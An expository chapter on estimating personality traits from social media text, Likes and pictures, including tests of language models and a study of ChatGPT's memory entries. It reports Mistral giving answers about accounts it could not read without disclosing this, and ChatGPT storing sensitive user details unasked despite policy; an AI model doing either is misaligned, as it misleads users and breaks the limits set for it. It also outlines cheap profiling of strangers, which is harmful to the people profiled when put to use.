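The alternative is to start from every word people use, which Schwartz and colleagues call the open-vocabulary approach. They required each volunteer to have written at least 1,000 words. Volunteers wrote an average of 4,129 words across 206 status updates, for a total of 15.4 million messages.

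They extracted two kinds of feature. The words and phrases were sequences of one to three words, including emoticons and misspellings, that at least 1% of the volunteers had used. To decide which sequences count as phrases, the researchers compared how often the words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

pointwise mutual information = log( p(phrase) / product of p(word) )

If "happy" makes up one word in 1,000 and "birthday" one in 2,000, "happy birthday" would appear by chance once in 2 million words. If it actually appears once in 2,500 words, it is 800 times as common as expected by chance and clearly a phrase. This filter left 24,530 words and phrases.

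The other features were 2,000 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same messages. An algorithm called latent Dirichlet allocation found them without any information about who wrote what. One topic contains "human", "spiritual", "existence" and "universe". A person's use of a topic is a weighted sum over their words:

p(topic | person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

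Suppose "spiritual" makes up 0.2% of Ruth's words and belongs to this topic half the time, and "universe" makes up 0.1% and belongs to it a fifth of the time. Together they contribute 0.1% + 0.02% = 0.12% to her use of the topic. A topic summarizes many words, much as a component summarizes many pages.

Many of the words associated with each trait are unsurprising. Extraverts wrote "party", "love you" and "ladies". People high in neuroticism wrote "depressed" and "sick of", while emotionally stable people mentioned sports, the beach and church. People high in openness wrote about art, dreams and the universe, and people low in openness used abbreviations such as "2day" and "ur". Introverts wrote about computers, reading and manga, which is another reason to doubt the trait labels in the LiveJournal study.

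Searching through so many words requires a very large sample. When Schwartz and colleagues looked for words that distinguish men from women, they found no statistically significant ones among 50 people, 7 among 500, 1,489 among 5,000 and 13,152 among 50,000. A psychologist with a few hundred volunteers is usually better off using a dictionary.

Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, refined the method. They trained on 66,732 myPersonality volunteers and tested on 4,824 others. Besides how often each person used a word, they recorded whether the person had ever used it, which brought the total to 51,060 features. They dropped those with little or no relation to the trait and condensed the rest to 5,106 with a fast relative of singular-value decomposition. Then they fitted a ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that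 minimise

Σ(x − y)² + λ Σw²

where x is the questionnaire score and y the estimate. The added term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without it, a regression with thousands of overlapping inputs can give one word a huge positive weight and a near-synonym a huge negative one, which fits the volunteers well and strangers badly.

The table compares the results. The first text column shows results for a model that uses only LIWC categories, the second for the open-vocabulary model of Schwartz and colleagues, and the third for the refined model of Park and colleagues. All figures are correlations or close equivalents.

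| Trait | Likes | LIWC | Open vocabulary | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 or lower | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 or lower | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 or lower | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The open vocabulary predicted every trait better than the LIWC dictionary, and adding LIWC to it brought no improvement. Text also did about as well as Likes, or slightly better. But these studies all drew on the same pool of mostly young myPersonality volunteers, so they don't confirm one another as independent studies would. It is also unclear how well the words that predicted traits in 2011 would work on posts written today, and words such as "2day" have surely become dated.

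Some of the remaining error comes from the questionnaire scores used as labels. Park and colleagues found that the model's estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.41 on average among people who had answered 100 items, and at 0.34 among those who had answered only 20. The model also separates the traits less cleanly than a questionnaire does. Its estimates of different traits correlated with one another at 0.29 on average, compared with 0.19 for the questionnaire scores, so a person it rates high on one trait will too often get a similar rating on another. It does even worse on some narrower traits, such as cautiousness, a part of conscientiousness, for which its estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at only 0.08.

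### Narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy

Other researchers have tried to estimate traits that people would be less happy for others to know about. The "dark triad" consists of narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (manipulation and deceit) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of empathy). As with the Big Five, everyone falls somewhere on each scale, and a high score is not a diagnosis. In *The Dark Side of Facebook*, Garcia and Sikström (2014) used latent semantic analysis, which applies singular-value decomposition to word counts, and concluded that these traits show in status updates.

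Maxim Leberecht and colleagues compared seven algorithms for the task in a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Research in Personality*. According to StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You’re a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026), the data came from 266 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small online tasks. The researchers had each person's 15 latest Facebook updates and answers to three questionnaires. They computed 144 features, including dictionary categories, emotional tone, age and gender. A random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees, had the smallest errors for all three traits and clearly beat the other algorithms in 15 of 18 comparisons. Plain linear regression did much worse.

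These results don't establish how accurate the estimates are. StudyFinds gives no correlations and no comparison with guessing the average, and the researchers caution that their error figures are meaningful only relative to one another. Even the best method could be only slightly better than guessing. Linear regression's failure is unsurprising. With 144 weights and 266 people, its errors would be about one and a half times as large as those from guessing the average if every feature were random noise, so almost any method that guards against overfitting would beat it.

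StudyFinds also writes that the programs used "nothing more than the words" people posted, but its own account shows that they used age and gender too. These mattered more than word choice for Machiavellianism and about as much for narcissism. Only the psychopathy predictions relied almost entirely on language, including swearing and words about perception and action. Estimating someone's Machiavellianism mainly from the fact that they are, say, a young man is stereotyping, even if the result is a precise number.

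*Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025), by Aldo Cerulli and colleagues, gives further reason for caution. It covers about 57,000 Reddit comments by 114 Americans. According to PsyPost's *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced*, estimates of dark traits from the text did not match what people reported about themselves. The sample is even smaller than Leberecht's, but it has far more text per person, which gave the method a better chance of working.

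### What profile pictures add

Pictures seem to add little on their own. In *What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality*, Segalin, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) analysed 11,736 profile pictures, one per myPersonality user. Extraverted and agreeable people tended to have warm-coloured pictures with several faces, and neurotic people more often chose pictures taken indoors. A classifier that combined such cues judged extraversion and neuroticism more accurately than the averaged ratings of human observers, but the individual cues were extremely weak. The correlations counted as significant averaged less than 0.02 across the full sample. With 11,736 people, a correlation must reach about 0.018 to pass even the usual 5% test, and no group of features averaged that much, so the number of significant links looks too high. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with the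 favourite pictures of 300 Flickr users, in which a program reached 54% accuracy on the traits people reported for themselves and 65% on the traits strangers attributed to them. Pictures may therefore reveal more about the impression a person makes than about how that person would answer a questionnaire. They may be more useful alongside other data. A 2018 meta-analysis cited in *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* found that accuracy improves when researchers combine several kinds of digital footprint and add demographic details.

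## Can large language models judge personality without being trained to?

The models described so far use volunteers' questionnaire scores to learn which Likes or words go with which trait. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. That text contains many descriptions of people, so the model may associate "never misses a deadline" with conscientiousness before anyone trains it on questionnaire scores.

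### Three ways to use a language model

The simplest way to get a personality judgment from a large language model is to ask for one. Suppose someone pastes three posts by Ruth's brother into a chatbot: "Garage finally sorted, labels and everything", "Skipping the party, my telescope arrived" and "Why do people take calls in the quiet carriage?" They ask only for a score from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. The chatbot might answer openness 4, conscientiousness 4, extraversion 2, agreeableness 3, neuroticism 3. Researchers call this zero-shot inference because the request includes no examples of posts paired with correct scores.

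The formula based on his follower count put his extraversion at 3.3, and since he has never taken a personality test, nobody can say which estimate is closer. Asking the chatbot how sure it is doesn't help much. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) asked for a confidence rating with every estimate and found the model poor at recognising when a text was unrepresentative or contained too little information to judge.

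Alternatively, researchers can use the language model only to turn text into numbers. It converts a person's posts into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "The report is done at last" and "finally finished that paper" share no words, so a word count treats them as unrelated, but their embeddings are close. The researchers then fit a small model to volunteers' scores, much as Kosinski and colleagues did with their 100 components:

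estimated trait = α + β₁e₁ + β₂e₂ + … + βₙeₙ

Here the e's are the numbers in the embedding and the β's are the weights.

The most laborious method is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the language model itself on labelled posts until its weights fit the task. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. If W is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the adapted table is W + AB, where A has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and B has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. That leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Smaller language models can be fine-tuned without LoRA. Habib, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating pathways to automated personality prediction*, fine-tuned two of them on Reddit comments with a single graphics card, and the one with 11.8 million weights had about the same errors as the one with 125 million.

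Labelled data still help. Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, found that a small model trained on embeddings predicted personality traits better than zero-shot requests to GPT-4o. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that, for written answers to assessment questions, scores agreed better with self-reports the more the researchers customised the model, and zero-shot models did worst.

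### The early result

Peters and Matz (2023) ran the best-known test of the zero-shot method in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*. From the myPersonality data, they selected 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and posted at least 200 Facebook status updates. They gave each person's latest 200 updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in batches of 20, with a request much like the one above, which they repeated three times before averaging the answers.

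The estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.27 on average for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, or 0.29 overall. Both models reached much of this accuracy after one batch of 20 status updates. The model that Park and colleagues trained on volunteers' posts had averaged about 0.38.

Correlation measures only whether the model puts people in roughly the right order, so it doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low overall. Both GPT models rated users as less agreeable, less conscientious and more neurotic than the users rated themselves. Someone with labelled data could measure this offset and correct it. With a correlation of 0.31, the typical error of the corrected scores would be about 5% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone. Without labelled data, the raw scores could easily be less accurate than that guess.

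The errors also differed by gender. Women's questionnaire scores were slightly higher than men's on agreeableness, and both models greatly exaggerated this gap. They also missed the clear gender difference in neuroticism. Both models made larger errors for men on agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, while GPT-4 made larger errors for women on extraversion. The models ranked people about equally well within each gender, though, so the problem is the level of the scores.

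The pattern was less stable for age. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness, but GPT-4 did not. "Older" means the older half of a group whose average age was 24, so the result is very weak evidence about people in their sixties.

### Have newer models done better?

The tests of 2025 and 2026 give no sign of it, although none of them is a clean comparison.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, gave GPT-4 and four small open models a simpler task, deciding whether a trait was present or absent. The texts were student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. Because many labels were lopsided, the researchers looked at the F1 score, which for one class is

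F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of people the model puts in a class who belong there, and recall is the share of people in the class whom the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If 80 of 100 people are introverts and a model calls everyone an introvert, it is 80% accurate. Its F1 is 0.89 for introverts but 0 for extraverts, so its macro-F1, the average of those two scores, is 0.44.

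Only 13 of the 135 experiments reached an F1 of 0.5 on both classes, which is about what coin flips would achieve on evenly split labels. The best result came from Mistral, a small open model, which scored about 0.6 on both classes for agreeableness in the Facebook texts. Adding trait definitions and lists of adjectives to the prompt made the models more likely to answer that a trait was present, whether or not it was. The Reddit test was especially hard because the median post had 25 words and the model judged each post by itself.

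Text length seems to matter a lot. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on three kinds of text. On single Facebook statuses from 164 people, averaging 17 words, only 4 of 50 correlations between the models' estimates and the personality labels were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. On 2,468 student essays of about 670 words, GPT-5.4-mini's estimates correlated with the labels on all five traits, from 0.12 for neuroticism to 0.22 for conscientiousness. No model, old or new, consistently outperformed the others.

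The average for the essays, 0.17, is well below GPT-4's 0.31, but Harbison and Goel used only high and low labels, which discard information. Splitting two bell-shaped scores at their medians reduces a correlation of r to (2/π) × arcsin(r), which turns 0.31 into 0.20. GPT-5.4-mini therefore came close to the older result with about a fifth as much text per person. A fair test would give the largest recent models the same 200 updates per user that Peters and Matz used, since GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are their makers' smaller models. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 study compared accuracy for men and women or for different ages, so it is unknown whether those gaps have closed.

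Harbison and Goel also tested what the models were responding to. They replaced roughly 30% to 40% of the words with underscores, including those about topics and personal details, and kept grammatical words such as "the" and words about emotion and thinking. In the essays, the correlation for agreeableness barely changed, while that for conscientiousness fell from 0.22 to 0.12. In 226 forum posts where students introduced themselves, GPT-4o-mini's correlation for extraversion fell from 0.23 to 0.06. The model had probably relied on topics in these posts, and it often justified a high extraversion rating by pointing to sports or fitness. With one version of the prompt, it did so for 14 correct ratings and 14 incorrect ones.

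Models may judge personality better from text that people write about themselves on request. Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had models score short personal narratives. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* reports that the models predicted personality as well as or better than the people closest to the writers. Such narratives give a model far more information about the writer than a post complaining about a train.

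### PANDORA and labels that people give themselves

Since myPersonality stopped sharing data, many researchers have turned to PANDORA, a collection of about 17 million Reddit comments by some 10,000 users. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists PANDORA's three kinds of label as the Big Five, Myers-Briggs types and the Enneagram, a popular scheme of nine types. Big Five labels are much scarcer than Myers-Briggs labels. Di Cursi and colleagues had Big Five labels for 1,608 users, while *Less but Better* (2025) reports 9,084 users with a Myers-Briggs type.

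The dataset records personality types that users announced on Reddit, perhaps after a free online quiz, and no researcher tested them. The test's poor reliability makes these labels unreliable too. The labels also come only from people who care enough about personality types to display one. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) reports that Reddit users in the data are more often introverted, intuitive and thinking types than the general population.

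The most impressive scores in the field come from predicting Myers-Briggs labels. *Less but Better* reports that GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 reached macro-F1 scores of about 60 out of 100 on PANDORA's Myers-Briggs types with zero-shot requests. *Ask, Answer, and Detect* (2025) reports 82.7 for a trained method in which a language model answers questionnaire items as if it were the user. On the sensing–intuition pair alone, this method scored 95.45, against 56.98 for a rival method. The gap could be that large because the trained model found a real signal in the comments, or because it learned some quirk of how people who discuss types on Reddit write.

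The problem is clearer in a dataset from PersonalityCafe, a forum about personality types. In *From Post To Personality*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on its posts, added similar users' posts and types to each request, and reached 89% to 95% accuracy on the four pairs. But one of the programs they compared it with was 86% accurate on sensing versus intuition with an AUC of 0.53, barely better than random ranking. Its accuracy was high because most people on the forum call themselves intuitive. Ma and colleagues also do not list deleting the names of types from the posts among their cleaning steps, so their model may have taken some of its answers directly from the text.

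### What changes when nobody needs volunteers

Until recently, anyone who wanted to estimate strangers' traits first had to train a model on questionnaires and posts collected from the same group of people. Stillwell and Kosinski collected such data with a quiz that ran for five years. Peters and Matz argue that this requirement kept automated profiling from spreading, and that language models remove it. An employer, a landlord or a former partner can now paste someone's posts into a chatbot and ask for an estimate of their personality.

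Judging personality with a large language model costs little. Two hundred status updates of 17 words each, plus the instructions, come to roughly 5,400 tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, that is about half a cent per person, or about $5,000 for a million people. Getting the posts may be harder, since platforms such as X now restrict or charge for bulk access.

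Providers can make their models refuse to judge personality, but that protection has gaps. In tests by Di Cursi and colleagues, GPT-4 gave no usable answer for 679 of 14,221 Reddit texts and answered the other 95%. The failures the researchers inspected came from its safety filters. The four open models ran on the researchers' own equipment, where no provider can see the requests or block an account. Users could also run models this way to analyse their own posts without sending them to anyone.

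A team with labelled data from volunteers can measure how often its predictions are wrong, at least for people like those volunteers. Someone who pastes a job applicant's posts into a chatbot gets five trait scores with no way to know whether they are accurate, and the applicant may never learn that the scores exist. The chatbot can then write a message tailored to the estimated traits.

### Models that look people up

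With a browsing model, the person asking doesn't need to collect the posts. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only an X username and asked for the owner's age group, gender, social class and political leaning. Success with these demographic attributes wouldn't imply success with personality traits such as neuroticism, because the Likes study showed that computers can estimate age and gender from online behaviour much better than they can estimate any Big Five score.

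The researchers created 48 artificial accounts, 21 of which X suspended, and used the accounts of 1,384 real people who had shared their usernames and demographic details in a 2018 survey. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 looked up the accounts without refusing and inferred the attributes with what the researchers call moderate to high accuracy. The age result should be read with caution because one category covered everyone from 25 to 64 and the median age in the original survey was 33, so a program that always answered "adult" would probably be right for most people.

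On the artificial accounts, which had little activity, the models used names and profile pictures to guess gender and politics. This introduced biases that largely disappeared among the more active real users. One model, Mistral, answered the questions even though it couldn't read the accounts. Its output showed this only when the researchers asked it to explain its choice, so a user could have mistaken its first answer for a finding. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that providers block such lookups in public products and allow them only for vetted researchers. Agents that compile whole dossiers take this ability further.

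### What ChatGPT stores about its users

People also tell chatbots things they would not post. ChatGPT has a memory feature that saves notes about a user for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026) examines what the feature saves. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, used their right under EU data-protection law to obtain their ChatGPT records and donated them to the study. The records contained 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

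The researchers found an explicit request to remember or forget something for only 4% of entries. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked, though the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and may have missed requests phrased differently. By their count, 28% of entries contained personal data and 7% contained data in specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless the user asks.

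Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries. One recorded that a user had been lonely at times despite having friends and family. The psychological entries describe mental states rather than Big Five scores, and most are milder than that example. Desires, which the researchers define to include any preference or goal, made up 73% of them. In October 2026 a widely shared post on X claimed that ChatGPT was "secretly writing a psychological profile of every user". Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) points out that the study covers stored entries from a small group, and that users can review and delete their memories.

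Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a ChatGPT memory appear somewhere in the user's history. They describe this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users wrote, but a high overlap is easy to reach when the history is long. Their check of meaning is a better guide. GPT-4o judged 77% of entries to be stated in or paraphrased from the user's messages, and 9% to have weak or no support. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

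People write public posts for an audience, and anyone who can see a post can run a model on it. A chat normally reaches only the company that runs the chatbot, but someone who wants help may state a diagnosis, a debt or a plan to leave a job outright, so the company can store the fact without inferring anything. Chats may be a poor source for Big Five scores, however. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, 600 people talked to GPT-4 in different roles in a 2024 experiment by Peters, Cerf and Matz. GPT-4's estimates correlated with their questionnaire scores at about 0.44 when its role was to assess their personality, and were least accurate when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

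## How accurate are the estimates, for groups and for one person?

Published correlations between estimated traits and questionnaire scores range from −0.35 to 0.77, so no single study is a good guide to how well these methods work. In meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, the typical correlation is between 0.3 and 0.4. Estimates this accurate are useful for reaching a large group of people but of little use for learning about one person.

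### The pooled figures

*Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) pooled studies of Facebook and other platforms. Its results, as listed in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024), were 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness.

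Some of the pooled studies had not built a predictive model and only correlated single indicators, such as the number of friends, with a trait. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) therefore pooled 23 Facebook studies that did predict people's scores. The average correlation was 0.34. Extraversion was again the easiest trait to predict (0.39), and agreeableness was the hardest (0.28).

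The two results rely on much of the same data. Sixteen of Marengo and Montag's 23 studies came from the papers Azucar and colleagues had already gathered, and 17 used myPersonality data. Marengo and Montag used a statistical model that accounts for shared volunteers, but no model can make up for the lack of data on other people. The 0.34 figure therefore largely describes how predictable the users of one quiz app were before 2012.

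Some entries in Marengo and Montag's table are also too high. The 0.57 for extraversion in the study by Bachrach and colleagues is based on that study's doubtful R² of 0.33. Six of the 23 studies did not test their models on held-out data. Two of these, with 537 and 250 users, have the highest averages in the table, 0.67 and 0.66.

### What a correlation of 0.40 means

Suppose that questionnaire scores and estimates both follow bell curves, and measure everything in standard deviations. Two formulas then turn a correlation r into something easier to picture:

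share of people sorted into the correct half = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

95% range for one person = estimate ± 1.96 × √(1 − r²)

A third measure is the average actual score of the tenth of users with the highest estimates. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and these users' actual scores average r times that far above it.

| Correlation | Example | Variance explained | Correct half | 95% range | Average score of top tenth |
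|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Guessing | 0% | 50% | ±1.96 | 0 |
| 0.29 | Agreeableness, pooled | 8% | 59% | ±1.88 | +0.51 |
| 0.34 | All traits, pooled | 12% | 61% | ±1.84 | +0.60 |
| 0.40 | Extraversion, pooled | 16% | 63% | ±1.80 | +0.70 |

Ruth's brother has an estimated extraversion of 3.3. If the model behind it had a correlation of 0.40, and scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the 1-to-5 scale, his questionnaire score would have a 95% chance of lying between about 1.9 and 4.7, which covers most of the scale. The range would be only slightly wider without any data about him. Using such estimates to label people like him extraverts or introverts would give the wrong label about 37 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

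The same model is much more useful for groups. If an advertiser picks the 10% of users with the highest extraversion estimates, the average member of that group is more extraverted than about three quarters of all users. Only about 27% of the group are actually among the most extraverted 10%, but the advertiser can tolerate these errors because it cares about the group's average.

Averages of many estimates are also more reliable than single ones, because random errors cancel. With 1,000 people, individual errors of 0.92 standard deviations shrink to an uncertainty of about 0.03 in the group's average. But if a model rates everyone as too neurotic, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, averaging doesn't remove the error, even across a million people. Marengo and Montag concluded that predictions from Facebook data were not fit for assessing individuals but could be useful for groups. The calculation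 above supports this as long as the group resembles the volunteers.

### The ceiling set by the questionnaire

Some of the error comes from the questionnaire. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) cites a meta-analysis which found that when people take the same Big Five test twice, a few weeks apart, their scores correlate at between 0.67 and 0.85, depending on the trait and the test. This retest correlation is one measure of reliability.

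A person's true score is the average they would get over a great many retakes of a questionnaire. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.81, scores from one sitting correlate with true scores at √0.81, or 0.9. Even a program that predicted every true score exactly would therefore reach a correlation of only 0.9 with the labels. For reliabilities of 0.67 to 0.85, this ceiling runs from 0.82 to 0.92. Models that reach correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 are far below it, so noisy questionnaires explain only a small part of their errors.

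The 2013 Likes study by Kosinski and colleagues compared its accuracy for each trait with the retest correlation of its questionnaire. For openness the two were close, 0.43 against 0.50, which suggested that a person's Likes reveal almost as much about this trait as taking the test again. But the questionnaire was short and 0.50 is a poor retest correlation, so it would be fairer to say that Likes were nearly as accurate as an unreliable test.

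By a rough calculation, a more reliable questionnaire would raise the correlation for Likes but widen the gap between Likes and a retest. With a reliability of 0.50, no measure can be expected to correlate with the questionnaire above √0.50, or 0.71, so the 0.43 for Likes implies a correlation of about 0.43 / 0.71 = 0.61 with true openness. If the reliability were 0.80, Likes would correlate with the questionnaire at about 0.61 × √0.80, or 0.54, and a retest would correlate at 0.80, so the gap would grow from 0.07 to 0.26.

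### Do computers judge people better than their friends do?

The most widely repeated claim about accuracy comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The study used 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire on myPersonality. A model predicted their scores from their Facebook Likes, and Facebook friends rated some of them on ten items, two for each trait. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings.

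According to the University of Cambridge's announcement, the computer needed ten Facebook Likes to judge personality better than a work colleague, 70 to do better than a friend or flatmate, 150 to do better than a parent or sibling, and 300 to do better than a spouse. The average Facebook user had about 227 Likes.

One objection is that two items per trait is a crude way to find out what a friend knows. A short rating is unreliable, and unreliability drags a correlation down. Youyou and colleagues allowed for this with the standard correction:

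corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the self-report × reliability of the friend's rating)

If the self-report had a reliability of 0.9 and the friend's rating 0.5 (invented figures), an observed correlation of 0.33 would be corrected to 0.49. The researchers treated the computer's estimates as free of measurement error and corrected their correlation only for error in the self-report, so the adjustment raised the friends' correlation more than the computer's. The corrected figure for friends looks about right. Mottus, McCrae and colleagues compared self-reports with ratings by people who knew the person, using a full-length questionnaire, and found correlations from 0.36 to 0.65, with an average of 0.49.

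The computer's 0.56 is harder to confirm, because Marengo and Montag list much lower correlations for the same paper, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.51 for openness, with an average of 0.43 across 1,919 users. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* reports reliabilities of 0.84 to 0.93 for the 100-item questionnaire among Facebook users in those years. Correcting for that measurement error would raise the 0.43 average only to about 0.46. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in how many Likes the users had, since 0.56 is the accuracy Youyou and colleagues expected for someone with 227 Likes.

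The typical user has far fewer Likes than that. The median in the 2013 study was 68, and with that many, on the announcement's scale, the computer does about as well as a friend or flatmate. It judges personality better than a spouse does only for people who use the Like button heavily. The benchmarks for colleagues, relatives and spouses are also a looser comparison than the one with the volunteers' own friends, because they come from an earlier meta-analysis of other people who took other questionnaires.

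My own reservation would be about the yardstick. <br>

The comparison scores the model and the friends by how closely they match what people report about themselves. The model was trained on the questionnaire scores of thousands of other volunteers, while each friend answered from their own impression. If a man thinks of himself as easy-going and everyone who knows him disagrees, the scoring favours a model that has learned how men like him describe themselves over a friend who rates him honestly. *Computational Personality Assessment* (Stachl, Boyd and colleagues, 2021) lists the choice of such a standard among the field's open problems.

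Youyou and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by checking the judgments against facts other than the questionnaire. The computer's scores predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' self-ratings. This is an advantage for predicting those outcomes, but it is weaker evidence that the computer measures personality better, because Likes also reveal politics directly. An openness score built from Likes can partly reflect a person's party, and it will then predict their vote for reasons that have little to do with openness.

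### Why many published figures are too high

Novikov and colleagues reviewed 220 articles on automatic personality inference, all from 2017 or later. They checked whether researchers had used separate data for training the model, choosing between versions of it, and running the final test.

Researchers need a separate set of people for choosing a model because they usually try many versions. If a team tested 50 unrelated models with no predictive power on 250 people and reported the best, chance alone would give a correlation of about 0.14. The small public sample of myPersonality data has 250 users, and almost 30 of the reviewed papers used it, so the field has been choosing its methods on the same few people for years.

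Only 44 of the articles, about 20%, explicitly kept the three sets apart. Many of these reported only error sizes, which can't be converted into correlations without more information, and 24 studies remained after further exclusions. To put their results on one scale, Novikov and colleagues simulated 10 million people for each possible correlation and found the one that would produce each reported accuracy. They put the highest credible correlation at 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait. At 0.48, a model would correctly place 66% of people in the upper or lower half for a trait. The pooled averages are lower, as expected, because these limits reflect the best results from careful studies.

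Accuracies above the reliability ceiling are suspect. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85 and the researchers split people evenly into high and low scorers, a judge who knew everyone's true score would match the labels only about 87% of the time. A higher accuracy means that the classes were uneven or that information about the questionnaire answers leaked into the model. Panfilova and Turdakov cite a neural network with accuracies of 89% to 94%. One paper in the review reported perfect classification on three of the five traits, although people don't score exactly the same when they retake a test.

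Correlations can also be high because the task is easier. As with the favourite pictures on Flickr, programs predict strangers' impressions of a person better than the person's own answers. For extraversion, the correlations with strangers' impressions reach 0.7 or even 0.83. Novikov and colleagues point out that the strangers and the program see the same material, so the program only has to learn how people react to it.

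### Does the score measure the trait?

A correlation of 0.45 with a questionnaire leaves most of the variation in the estimates unexplained, and it matters what explains the rest. Bleidorn and Hopwood (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory*, argue that researchers should hold a model to the same standards as any new psychological test. Its indicators should make sense, its scores for different traits should be distinct, and each score should relate to people's lives as the trait does. Novikov and colleagues found that most studies had checked only agreement with a questionnaire.

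Only some of the indicators behind these estimates make obvious sense. Liking "Cheerleading" is a plausible sign of extraversion, while it is hard to see why Liking "Getting Money" should go with low neuroticism. In a 2020 study that the review describes, Lynn and colleagues asked two personality researchers to mark the pieces of text they found most revealing, then compared their choices with the model's. The experts agreed with the model on openness and agreeableness, but on the other three traits the agreement was no better than chance. The model could still be right, since it may pick up cues that experts miss, but nobody can defend an estimate to the person it describes with evidence that even specialists don't recognise.

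Estimates of different traits also tend to be correlated, as they were in Park and colleagues' model. One reason is that liking a single page, such as "Hello Kitty", can shift several estimates at once. When Calefato and colleagues ran a commercial-style profiling tool on software developers, two dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in all five scores, so five scores for a job applicant may contain closer to two separate pieces of information. In the studies where Novikov and colleagues could make the comparison, the estimate of a trait often correlated less with the questionnaire score for that trait than with the model's estimates of other traits.

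The hardest standard for the estimates to meet is predicting outcomes in people's lives. Even if conscientious people pay their bills on time and a model's estimates of conscientiousness correlate with the questionnaire at 0.5, people with high estimates may not pay on time. Novikov and colleagues simulated a case in which a trait correlated with an outcome at 0.5, but a stand-in that correlated with the trait at 0.5 correlated with the outcome at −0.5. This can happen when the model's errors are systematic and are themselves correlated with the outcome. For example, if a model mistook a taste for thrift pages for conscientiousness, and people short of money Liked those pages, the people it scored highest could be the latest to pay.

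Real data look better than this worst case. Carlson and Herdman collected published examples and found that even when two measures correlated at only 0.3, their correlations with an outcome differed by less than 0.1 in 45% of cases. They still advised against using a substitute measure that correlates with the original below 0.5, a threshold that would exclude nearly every model in this field.

### How much of it is age and gender?

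Gender alone could account for part of a model's accuracy on neuroticism. Suppose women average 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on that trait. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, a program given only each person's gender would reach a correlation of about 0.20 with neuroticism scores. The pooled correlation for neuroticism is 0.33. Removing the part that gender could supply would leave about 0.26, so on these assumptions the model would still capture something about the person beyond gender, but less than the pooled figure suggests.

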